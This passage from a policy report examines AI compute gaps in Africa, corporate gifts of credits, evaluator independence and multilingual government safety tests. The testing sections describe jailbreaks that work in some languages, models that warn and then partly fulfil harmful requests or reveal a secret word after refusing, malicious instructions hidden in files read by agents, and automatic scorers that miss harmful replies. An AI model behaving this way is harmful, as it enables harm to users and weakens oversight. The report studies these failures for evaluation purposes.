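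Gitau's figure, like a similar one from the World Economic Forum (2025), seems to leave out the computing that large companies need and the work of answering millions of users' questions once a model is in service. Gitau described it as time for "training as well as research". The Forum's figure is 7 million GPU hours of unmet demand for model training over three years among researchers, start-ups and smaller companies. Gitau's comes to 7.5 million hours over three years, or 7.1 million after subtracting the 5 per cent already available. The two figures probably share an origin, so the Forum's does little to confirm Gitau's.

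The 5 per cent may originally have been a share of people. UNDP's *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* describes a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for AI competitions. About 5 per cent had paid or better access to GPUs, and the rest used ordinary laptops or a free Google service. If Gitau's team took its 5 per cent from this survey, it treated a share of people as a share of GPU hours, which would explain how a continent with thousands of GPUs could appear to have 20.

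Gitau's company also ranks countries by demand, and Nigeria comes first because of its large population, 110 million internet users and strong online commerce. These factors suggest how much computing a country might eventually use, but not how many researchers have a job ready to run or how many would still want the time at $3 an hour. The type of chip matters too, because a new GPU can do several times as much work in an hour as one from 2020.

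Qhala co-founded a centre in Nairobi that offers free computing, according to Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80*, so it has a reason to exaggerate demand. Even so, 408 GPUs is a tiny number by world standards. They would cost about $23 million at the server price assumed above. If the estimate is roughly right for researchers and small firms, donors could afford the chips, but getting the right people onto them and paying to keep them running would be harder.

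### Owning or renting

Martin Tisné, the founder of Current AI, which funds AI in the public interest, warned the same session about "white elephants", data centres that countries build and then barely use. Tisné thought some of the attention going to compute should go instead to data in local languages and support for open-source software. African operators have reported under-used racks, according to the World Economic Forum, even as researchers say they cannot get enough GPUs.

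Owning a cluster is expensive when it is little used, because staffing and replacing it cost almost the same whether or not anyone runs a job. In the estimate above, a GPU hour costs about $3 when the cluster is busy 70 per cent of the time and about $7 when it is busy 30 per cent of the time. If a cloud company charged $5 per GPU hour, owning would be cheaper only above roughly 40 per cent use.

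UCT has a good chance of staying above that level, since its existing cluster already has more work than it can handle. Donating a cluster to a new site with no established users would be much riskier. Donors therefore face an awkward choice, because the institutions with the fewest resources are rarely the ones that can make the best use of a cluster.

Renting avoids idle equipment, but Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2026) found that incompatible payment systems, unstable exchange rates and laws on where data may go restrict Africans' access to cloud computing. If the rand weakens, a university that budgets in rand may have to pay a tenth more for a service priced in dollars by the time its grant arrives.

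A local provider can remove some of these obstacles. Cassava now rents out GPUs in South Africa and keeps the data on the continent, according to iAfrica's *Cassava Technologies Deploys AI Factory in South Africa*. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) arranged for several of its grantees in eight other African countries to use Cassava's computing, so they don't have to run any hardware themselves.

Institutions can also get computing time abroad. Italy's Cineca computing centre is giving 1.5 million GPU hours to 130 African innovators, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). That averages about 11,500 hours each. The imagined cluster in Cape Town, shared equally among 300 users, would give each 1,300 hours a year. In October 2026 Finland offered to help South African researchers use its Lumi supercomputer, according to van Rooyen's *A Finnish supercomputer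 could help close South Africa's AI computing gap* (2026).

At the India session, Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance objected that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds make it impractical to share compute between distant countries. Such delays matter for a voice assistant that has to answer at once, but they hardly affect a week-long training run or a batch of test questions run overnight. Seow also suggested that charities combine their demand to negotiate lower cloud prices, a simpler step than setting up a regional pool of GPUs.

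Supporters of ownership reply that local staff learn by running machines. IDRC wants its partners to be able to build, test and maintain computing systems as well as use them, and staff learn little about cooling, networks or failed parts from a rented account. Yet people can learn much of this on old equipment. South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) gave retired servers to students at the University of the Witwatersrand in February 2026, according to CSIR's *Retired supercomputers power Africa's problem-solver pipeline*.

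The argument that owning a cluster builds skills is also weaker for AI testing than for computing in general. Someone who writes test questions, checks the marking and interprets the results gains the same experience on a rented GPU as on a local one. A country that wants more system administrators has a good reason to own a cluster, but one that mainly wants evaluators might do better to rent GPUs and spend the savings on salaries. IDRC's project pays for both the cluster and cloud access, so UCT could run its steady work on its own machines and rent extra time for occasional large jobs.

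### Time for safety testing

UCT does not appear to have reserved any part of the cluster for safety testing. iAfrica lists climate modelling, health forecasting, African languages and astronomy among the planned uses. Safety testing would presumably compete with these for time on the cluster.

The same donors do support AI safety work at UCT through the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the university runs with the Global Center on AI Governance. According to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*, the hub is AI4D's first laboratory for policy and governance. The UK government (2025) also expects it to develop tools for detecting risks in several African languages. UCT has promised AI4D laboratories access to the cluster, so the hub should qualify. A health regulator is not an obvious user of a research cluster, but it could ask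 the hub to run a test for it.

Most such tests would need very little of the cluster's time. Suppose the clinic chatbot from the earlier example used an open-weight model, and one server with eight GPUs produced 1,000 words a second across many conversations. The server could write 6,000 replies of 300 words in half an hour, using four GPU hours. A thousand tests of that size would take about 1 per cent of the imagined cluster's year. Doctors would need 300 hours to mark the replies from one test.

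Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* puts the cost of one place on a Cape Town programme at about $20,500, of which 2 per cent, or $410, is for compute. That would buy about 140 GPU hours at $3 each. Some safety work needs far more, such as retraining a model to see whether its safeguards survive, or running AI agents through long simulated attacks. A reserve of 5 per cent, nearly 20,000 GPU hours a year, would leave room for some of this work while taking little from other users.

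Quick access to GPUs may matter more than a large allowance. If a chatbot starts giving dangerous advice after an update, the hub needs a few GPUs that afternoon and can't wait for a share of next month's schedule. Running the test at UCT would also keep patients' questions on the university's own machines. But for a closed model, the hub would still need access and credits from the developer.

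## Company gifts of credits and computing time

The University of Cape Town will own its machines, but companies more often give away something they sell, such as credits for their models, hours on rented GPUs or their engineers' time. Accountants call a gift of goods or services an in-kind contribution.

In 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation, a charity that works mainly on health and poverty, promised $200 million in mixed support, with the largest part meant for health in poorer countries. The same year, Nvidia promised computing time worth $250 million to AI safety researchers in Britain. Britain is rich, but few universities can afford computing on the scale that AI companies use.

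### Anthropic and the Gates Foundation

Anthropic announced a four-year, $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation in May 2026. The foundation will provide grants, programme design and expertise, while Anthropic will provide credits for its Claude models and technical support from its staff, as Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters. The partners did not announce how much of the $200 million is cash. The total is four times that of a deal OpenAI made with the same foundation in January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million*.

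Researchers will use Claude to look for vaccines and treatments, starting with polio, HPV (a virus that causes cervical cancer) and preeclampsia (a dangerous disorder of pregnancy). Health ministries will get help using their data to assign staff, manage supplies and detect outbreaks. Other programmes cover literacy apps for sub-Saharan Africa and India, and tools for small farmers. Not every recipient is under-resourced. Some programmes serve American pupils and job seekers, and one supports the Institute for Disease Modeling, which is part of the Gates Foundation.

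The two partners chose the fields of work, and Anthropic announced no open call for proposals or rule for selecting projects. It plans to "engage" health ministries, which suggests that many ministries will respond to programmes designed elsewhere. The credits can be used only for Claude. Anthropic gave no expiry date for them and did not say what Claude would cost after the four years.

Anthropic and the Gates Foundation plan to release datasets and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for anyone to use. The first ones for education were due in 2026. The partners also want to pay for better data in African languages and release it to the whole industry, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Forms $200 Million Partnership With the Gates Foundation*. Leading speech recognition systems have an error rate above 60 per cent in Yoruba, more than ten times their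 rate in English, according to a Gates Foundation finding cited in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026).

A ministry could use such data to test or improve any company's model. But Anthropic did not promise that anyone would publish how well the funded systems work in clinics and schools. The farming programme also includes changes to Claude, so some of the work will improve Anthropic's own product.

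### Nvidia's pledge to British researchers

In October 2026, Nvidia announced that it would pay for $50 million of computing a year for five years on machines in Britain. The machines belong to its "Cloud Partners", companies that rent out Nvidia chips. Researchers will receive computing time but no money (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*, 2026), so a laboratory cannot use the gift to hire anyone.

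Part of the computing time will go to three groups: BOLD, a laboratory led by the University of Oxford; SOFAIR, led by University College London; and Imperial College London. Most of the time is for other British researchers in AI safety and security. Nvidia did not announce who will choose among them or whether they can carry unused hours into the next year. If they cannot, and the first users get access six months late, $25 million of the gift will be lost. Nvidia had also not yet selected the cloud companies or agreed terms with them.

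The computing time is only for research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Nvidia lists secure agents, the security of open models and defences against real threats as research topics. A group checking an ordinary chatbot's medical advice in Welsh would probably not qualify. Some of the planned research involves two Nvidia products, the OpenShell software for running agents securely and a design called Sentry. Nvidia wants the research to be reproducible and to produce benchmarks, but it announced no rules on who may publish what.

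The company's payments go to firms that buy its chips, so some of the money may also come back as orders. That would lower the real cost of the gift without making the computing hours less useful to researchers.

### What the gifts are worth

A gift of credits has at least three values. The first is its list price, which the provider normally announces. The second is what the recipient would have paid for the same help elsewhere, which can be much lower, as with tied aid. The third is what the gift costs the provider.

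The cost to a provider of donating credits or computing time depends on how busy its machines are. If they would otherwise stand idle, answering a recipient's questions costs little more than the electricity. If they are full, the provider has to turn away a paying customer, so the gift costs it nearly the full price. Credits that expire unused cost it almost nothing.

Suppose half of the $200 million partnership consists of Claude credits, and each dollar of credits costs Anthropic 40 cents to honour. If recipients use 70 per cent of the credits, they cost the company $28 million. The partnership would then cost $128 million in total, although both partners could still describe it as worth $200 million. The real figures may be quite different. Outsiders could estimate them if the partners published the amount of cash, the list price of the credits and the share of credits used.

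Nvidia has to pay other companies for the computing time it gives away, so the gift's cost to Nvidia should be closer to the announced value. The difference still depends on which price is used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in completed rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The two figures come from different samples, but they show how wide the range is. If Nvidia valued its gift at the advertised price and paid the lower one, $50 million of computing time a year would cost it about $39 million.

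The table converts $50 million into GPU hours at the 28 November rental prices given in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The last column compares the result with the World Economic Forum's figure for unmet African demand, about 2.3 million GPU hours a year (Tsado and Miller, *Africa's AI moment*).

| Nvidia chip | Price per GPU hour | GPU hours for $50 million | Multiple of yearly African demand |
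|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | 16.9 million | 7.3 |
| H200 | $6.88 | 7.3 million | 3.1 |
| B200 | $9.52 | 5.3 million | 2.3 |
| B300 | $10.85 | 4.6 million | 2.0 |

The B200 and B300 are newer and do more work in an hour, so the lower rows do not mean less computing. The African figure is rough, but on any of these chips, one year of a single company's gift to Britain would cover at least two years of the estimated African shortage.

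The same money would buy less in Africa. Sarah Rees, whose company Signwl tracks cloud prices, told allAfrica that renting an H100 there cost about $13.55 an hour in May 2026, compared with a world average of $7.32. Her world average is far above the November price in the table, probably because the two figures cover different suppliers. Even at $13.55 an hour, filling the African shortage would cost about $32 million a year, less than two-thirds of what Nvidia has promised Britain.

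A pledge in dollars also exposes the recipient to price changes. H100 rents rose 35 per cent during 2026 and H200 rents rose 160 per cent, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Another 35 per cent rise would cut the yearly gift from 16.9 million H100 hours to 12.6 million. British researchers would get more hours if rents fell. A pledge in GPU hours would move this risk to Nvidia, which could bear it much more easily.

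### How free credits turn into a bill

Suppose a health ministry receives three years of credits and uses them to build a chatbot for its clinics. Its programmers write the software for one company's interface, the set of commands a program uses to send questions to a model and get answers back. They link the model to the clinics' records, then spend months adjusting the instructions until this particular model behaves well. Doctors test the chatbot in each language.

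Next, staff get used to the system. Nurses learn which questions the chatbot handles badly. Technicians learn one supplier's tools and use them for the ministry's next project, because the tools are familiar and the credits make them free.

When the credits end, the ministry has to pay for a service that its clinics now depend on. Suppose the supplier charges $100,000 a year and a rival would charge $70,000. Switching to the rival would mean rewriting the software, repeating the tests and retraining staff. The table shows how the cost of switching affects the ministry's choice.

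| | Software built around one model | Software built to be portable |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving to the rival | $150,000 | $45,000 |
| Time for the $30,000 yearly saving to repay it | 5 years | 18 months |
| Highest yearly price at which staying is cheaper over three years | $120,000 | $85,000 |

With the first kind of software, the ministry would stay even if the supplier raised its price by nearly a fifth. With the second kind, the ministry would do better to leave at the current price, but it might not have to, because a supplier that knows its customer can leave has a reason to offer a discount.

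Some recipients may have to close their projects when their credits end. In a survey of African data scientists that UNDP described in 2024, the few who rented GPUs mostly paid with credits or investors' money, and most could afford only about $1,000 a month.

To make software portable, programmers can keep everything specific to one supplier in a small, separate part of the program, so that the rest stays the same when the model changes. The new model still needs testing, because it will make different mistakes. The ministry should therefore own its test questions and the doctors' marked answers, and keep them on its own machines.

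A ministry can also use a second supplier from the start. Running the test questions on another model every few months costs little and shows whether that model is good enough to replace the first. The ministry will also cope better if the first supplier withdraws its model without warning.

Cash solves more of the problem than either of these, because the recipient can spend it with any supplier or on staff. A company has little reason to pay for its rivals' products, but a foundation can pay for them. The Gates Foundation is providing the grants in its partnership with Anthropic, so it could let recipients spend some of that money on other companies' models. If only credits are on offer, a recipient can ask for a written limit on the price it will pay after the credits run out.

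The Nvidia gift carries less risk of lock-in. Most AI researchers already use Nvidia chips, and many cloud companies rent them out, so code written with the free hours should run elsewhere. The British groups could still come to depend on having that much computing time, as users in Cape Town might, and someone would then have to replace $50 million a year in 2031.

### The charge that philanthropy deepens dependence

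Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) criticize the Anthropic and Gates partnership in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*. They argue that philanthropy may be adding to poorer countries' dependence on technology that foreigners build, host and control. Many new health, education and farming services will rely on a single commercial model, and their builders will judge them by benchmarks from the company that sells it. Nobody knows what will happen to the services once the subsidy fades.

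The two critics also accept that the partnership will pay for real services and public data for people whom the market neglects, at a time when open alternatives are weaker. They propose that the funders pay for independent evaluation of the systems they support, and invest in open test materials that work with any model and will outlast any one supplier.

In the clinic example, independent evaluation would mean that someone other than Anthropic or the ministry's own programmers decided whether the chatbot was safe. The second change would give the ministry questions it could use to test Claude, a rival or a local model. Anthropic's promised benchmarks would partly provide these, but a company that writes a test for its own model may unintentionally choose questions the model handles well. Local doctors could reduce this risk by writing some of the questions and keeping them private.

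Neither change has to cost much. If one evaluation costs $50,000, 1 per cent of the $200 million would pay for 40. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend including this cost in each project's budget and agreeing on publication in the contract, before anyone has seen a result they would rather hide.

Their best evidence for such rules comes from medicine. In 2005 medical journal editors began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Before registration became mandatory, 57 per cent of large publicly funded heart trials had positive results, compared with 8 per cent afterwards. Other things may also have changed, but a fall that large suggests the earlier record was much too favourable.

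The critics have an interest here, because Eticas, the organisation behind their paper, sells audits of AI systems. Their charge is also a forecast, since the partnership was only announced in May and it is too early to know whether its recipients will be able to leave. But the terms matter because the partnership is large. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the money set aside for AI in development at $350 million to $600 million a year. The partnership averages $50 million a year, equal to 8 to 14 per cent of that, though some of it will be spent in the United States. They know of no major funder in this field that makes independent evaluation a binding condition.

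Anthropic says in its defence that it is helping in "areas where markets alone will not" bring the benefits of AI. HPV, for example, kills about 350,000 people a year, 90 per cent of them in low- and middle-income countries, where drug companies have less to gain. If the strongest available model helps scientists find a treatment sooner, they would be wrong to wait for an open one of the same quality. Lock-in matters little in such work, because a promising drug candidate remains useful after the credits run out, though it matters far more for a chatbot that nurses use every day.

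Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AI capability and safety must advance together". Companies train and test agents on thousands of GPUs, and academics with a few dozen cannot check whether a safeguard still works at that scale. The British government welcomed the gift and plans to make AI safety central to its presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

Both companies can add that cash on the same scale was probably never available. That is a reason for recipients to accept in-kind gifts, but it doesn't excuse leaving out the evaluation. Four years is also longer than most grants last. According to Khaleej Times, a white paper by the Emirates Foundation and others put the usual length at one to three years and urged philanthropists to pay for independent evaluation, local-language data and the technicians who keep a system working after its pilot ends.

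### Testing the provider's own products

Independent evaluation is harder when the evaluator depends on the company it is judging. A British laboratory that uses Nvidia's free computing hours to study OpenShell may find a serious flaw in it. Even without lying, the laboratory's staff might favour the company by testing the safer features first, softening a summary or giving it a few extra months before they publish. Even if they do none of this, readers of a favourable report can't be sure.

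Forbidding such research would be a mistake, because a company's help often makes its products easier to test. It would be better to set terms that let researchers publish unfavorable findings safely. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, proposed such terms in September 2026 in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outsiders with the same access as employees, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

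Under these conditions, no leading AI company may own or govern the evaluators it admits. The evaluators may not have other significant business with such companies or accept any reward that depends on their findings. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may remove passages only temporarily and for specific reasons, such as privacy or security. It may not punish evaluators for unwelcome conclusions, and such conclusions must not put their funding at risk. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's senior risk assessors.

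A regulator that tests a chatbot with free credits from the chatbot's developer would not meet some of these conditions. The regulator's ministry may be the developer's customer. The developer can also refuse to renew the credits after a bad report, without giving a reason. The regulator could ask for all the credits in advance, for a fixed term, with a written right to publish its findings.

The companies have not met all the conditions either. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out, and the letter's signatories had warned against that kind of tie. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for funding and access are still unsettled. It has discussed trials with nonprofit evaluators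 that would use their own money. That would remove Anthropic's payment, but it would limit participation to groups with generous donors and exclude a university in a poor country.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people in the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information it learns only from talking to employees if OpenAI formally confirms it, and can report a refusal to confirm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that the access they give falls well short of an employee's, since the evaluators cannot read internal messages and can speak only to certain staff.

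Written rules also miss some conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the Forum's longer standard for independent evaluations. The standard's checklist covers people who work for the company while they evaluate it, but leaves out recent jobs and pending offers. In one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the team could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The scientific journal PNAS treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

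Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the influence of future access. An evaluator who wants to be invited to test the next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently. A recipient whose credits come up for renewal every year has much the same incentive.

The remaining difficulty is who should pay. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund for assessments, starting through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. No single company could then cut off an evaluator that had embarrassed it. The companies would still jointly decide the fund's size, so it would need a board they did not control. If the fund also held credits, a regulator could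 test a company's model without relying on that company's goodwill for its next allowance.

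## Free testing tools and joint evaluations across languages

Regulators can get free testing software from governments instead of depending on a company. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit set up by the government, publishes Project Moonshot. Anyone may download, use and change them. Korea AISI, South Korea's AI safety institute, lists both as tools for the joint tests that a group of governments has run since 2024. The group includes Kenya, and the tests are good evidence of what a free tool can do for a country that could not have built one.

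### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation should start with a decision someone has to make, such as whether clinics may keep using a chatbot. France's AI institute advises testers with little money to ask which results would change their next step and to try a light test before a deep one, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

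The testers then build a task set of prompts, each with a rule for what counts as an acceptable reply. They get access to the model and fix its settings, including the maximum length of a reply and the "temperature", which controls how much replies vary. The software sends the prompts and stores the replies.

People, another AI model or both then score the replies. A scoring model receives the prompt, the reply and written instructions, and returns a label such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The testers check some of these labels by hand, calculate the results and write a report that lets others repeat the work.

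| Step | What a free tool supplies | What the recipient must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Nothing | A decision that the results could change |
| Task set | A file format and some public test sets, mostly in English | Local prompts, translators and rules for acceptable replies |
| Model access | Ready-made connections to common models | An account with credits, or GPUs and an open-weight model |
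| Running the prompts | Nearly everything | A programmer to install the tool and choose the settings |
| Scoring | A connection to a scoring model | Native speakers and subject experts |
| Report | Stored replies and calculated rates | Someone to interpret them, and the freedom to publish |

A free testing tool mostly helps with only one part of an evaluation, the software, but many institutions could not start without that help. Writing such software from scratch can take a very long time, according to Dias in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, published in February 2026 by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaign groups. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit on free AI models, which people cannot use without the data, computing power and skills to run them.

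### The network and its three joint tests

The governments that run the joint tests belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and dropped "safety" from the name a year later. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. Britain coordinates the network in 2026.

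When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, it had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only developing country among them, although India and China also have AI safety bodies, as Dias notes.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in the three joint tests the network had published by October 2026.

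| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | One closed model and one smaller open-weight model, both unnamed |
| Languages | 14, in one of three parts | 10 | 9 |
| Subject | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Five kinds of harm | Fraud and leaks of private data, with a separate part on hacking |
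| Size | Three public test sets | About 700 prompts in most languages | 156 tasks per language |
| Kenya's recorded part | None | Scored and analysed replies in Kiswahili | Wrote ten fraud tasks; translated, scored and analysed the Kiswahili part |

The pilot was mainly a rehearsal. Even so, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili (another name for Kiswahili).

### Safeguards in ten languages

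Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and results. The institutes translated English prompts from three public test sets into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, including English, on Moonshot. A third model scored the replies, and then native speakers at the institutes scored them too.

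The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, theft of intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). People judged a reply acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. Averaged over the languages, one model gave acceptable replies 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. Most languages had slightly lower rates than English, and none was more than about 15 per cent lower.

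That gap is smaller than many people might expect, and for privacy English did worse. English replies were about 8 per cent less likely to be acceptable than those in the best other language for one model, and about 14 per cent less likely for the other. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the attempts safely. South Korea's institute found 98 attempts that worked only in Korean and 29 that worked only in English.

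In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points for a single kind of harm. A Kenyan ministry may therefore be able to make a service much safer just by testing two models and choosing the better one.

Refusals differed in style as well as number. In every language, models usually gave a reason or suggested a legal alternative, but their explanations were poorer in Farsi than in English. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they tended to avoid a blunt "no", which speakers might find rude. More dangerously, in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, a model sometimes warned that a request was illegal and then partly fulfilled it. In one Kiswahili case, a model refused to reveal a secret word but then revealed it. Other Kiswahili replies switched to English, repeated the prompt or answered a different question.

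Translation also caused errors. Canadian staff translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the replies for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was supposed to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but it didn't test this in Canada because the copyright had expired there.

The results come from a single run in each language, with few scorers and two models released in 2024. They are better evidence of the kinds of failure to look for than of how today's models perform. But other work raises similar concerns. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that safety training can weaken in languages with little digital text and in prompts that mix languages, as many patients do when they talk. Adan and colleagues also cite a 2026 study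 by Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru that documented gaps in safety datasets for African languages.

The joint tests used written prompts, but patients who cannot read would have to talk to a clinic chatbot. The Gates Foundation gives error rates for speech recognition of over 60 per cent in Yoruba and under 6 per cent in English. If these rates count words, a ten-word question in Yoruba would reach the model with about six words wrong. A chatbot could pass every written test in Yoruba and still give dangerous advice because the patient's question was transcribed incorrectly.

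### How far to trust an automatic scorer

Automatic scoring would save more money than any other part of a free tool if it were reliable. In the multilingual test, the scoring model's ratings differed from human ratings on more than 5 per cent of replies in six of the ten languages: 18.9 per cent in Japanese, 15.0 in Telugu, 10.6 in Mandarin, 8.9 in Farsi, 8.3 in French and 6.7 in Korean. Often the reply opened with a warning and then gave harmful details, and the model rated it safe because of the warning.

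A scorer that rarely disagrees with people can still miss many harmful replies. Japan's institute published detailed counts for 800 replies to Japanese prompts, 400 from each of two models. People judged 111 of the 800 replies unacceptable, and the scorer caught only 52 of those. It still agreed with people about acceptability 93 per cent of the time, because most of the replies were harmless. Many of the replies were in English, so the counts only partly show how well the scorer handles Japanese.

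The same counts show that people could have found every harmful reply by reading only the 531 that the scorer had labelled as acceptable answers, which would have cut their work by a third. Those 531 included all 59 of the harmful replies it missed, and it never called a reply harmful when people thought it was acceptable. This shortcut would be riskier in Kiswahili, where some replies refused a request but still fulfilled part of it. Kenya's institute also found that the scorer had failed to recognise a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi", meaning "Sorry, I can't".

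Scoring was harder in the test of AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes gave two models simulated tools, such as email, and asked them to carry out tasks. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent had to read. Two other models scored everything the agent did as well as its final answer.

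One scoring model disagreed with people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the scoring models were generally too lenient. Part of the increase in disagreement since the multilingual test may come from a change in procedure. In that test, Japan's scorers could see the automatic labels, which may have nudged them towards agreement. The organisers of the agent test kept such labels off the main scoring sheet.

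On average, agents passed 46 per cent of the tasks with the stronger model and 23 per cent with the weaker one. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless task or being unable to work the tools. About 30 per cent of harmless tasks in English failed because the agent could not work the tools. Only the stronger model did better in English than in other languages. With 156 tasks per language, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

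### Kenya's part in the tests

Kenya's role grew between the two exercises. In the multilingual test, its staff worked on replies that Singapore had produced. For the agent test, they wrote ten tasks about fraud, including phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money) and impersonation. France was the only other country outside the leading pair to contribute new tasks. Kenyan staff co-authored both reports.

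Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model in any joint test. Of the four institutes that designed new parts of the agent test without leading it, only Kenya's has no recorded runs. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions. The researchers classify this as "extractive collaboration", in which Africans supply data, labour or some of the design while others control the rules and the machines.

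That label seems too harsh for the joint tests, since Kenya also gained experience and authorship. The records cannot show whether its staff wanted to run models and could not. Canada is rich and has no recorded model runs either, so the two countries may have agreed to specialise in languages. The multilingual prompts are public and the two models are open-weight, so Kenya's institute could run up to 699 Kiswahili prompts through both and get 1,398 replies. An eight-GPU server could generate these in about seven minutes at the speed assumed for Cape Town. Marking them at three minutes each would take about 70 hours.

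But the institute would be repeating a test that others had designed. To run its own, it would need a computing budget and the authority to choose what to test. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead the work on at least one kind of harm, including the scoring. They also want participants to be able to publish separately and reuse the tasks they helped to build. Singapore and Britain could grant most of this at little expense.

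The same researchers judged only two of 12 African evaluation projects highly independent. Neither was expensive. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, tested speech recognition using about 20 GPU hours under a Hewlett Foundation grant. A team at South African universities used its own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. Uhura, a test in six African languages, relied on free credits from OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it evaluated, and several of its authors worked there. The Uhura team published its results, but OpenAI could have ended the team's access at any time.

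### What a test in three languages costs

Suppose a regulator wants to put 500 prompts to four models in three languages. Its staff write the prompts in English, at 25 words each, and pay to have them translated into all three languages. Each model answers every prompt once in each language, which gives 6,000 replies. The prices below are assumptions and will vary a lot between countries. Companies charge for model use by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word.

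| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 37,500 words at 12 cents each | $4,500 |
| Check by another native speaker | 37,500 words at 4 cents each | $1,500 |
| Human scoring | 300 hours at $30 | $9,000 |
| Repeat scoring of one reply in five | 60 hours at $30 | $1,800 |
| Installing and running the free tool | 80 hours of a programmer's time at $40 | $3,200 |
| Model use, including an automatic scorer | 6 million tokens written at $15 a million and 12 million read at $3 a million | $126 |
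| **Total** | | **$20,126** |

Model use makes up less than 1 per cent of the total cost. A gift of $10,000 in credits would pay for it 79 times over but would not pay for any of the scoring. If a programmer would have needed six more weeks to write the software, the free tool saves the regulator $9,600, which makes it much more valuable than the credits, at least for this test.

People's time also determines the cost of expanding the test. Adding a fifth model would cost about $2,700, nearly all of it for scoring, because the translations already exist. Adding a fourth language would cost about $5,600. If the shortcut from the Japanese results worked in these languages, scorers could skip 100 of the first 300 hours, which would save $3,000.

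Comparing many models across many tests can take a lot of money and compute. Dias cites Stanford's HELM project, which sent more than 17 million queries to 30 models. It paid $38,001 for access to closed models and used an estimated 19,500 GPU hours to run open ones. A regulator that has to judge one chatbot does not need testing on that scale.

### Five steps for a developing country

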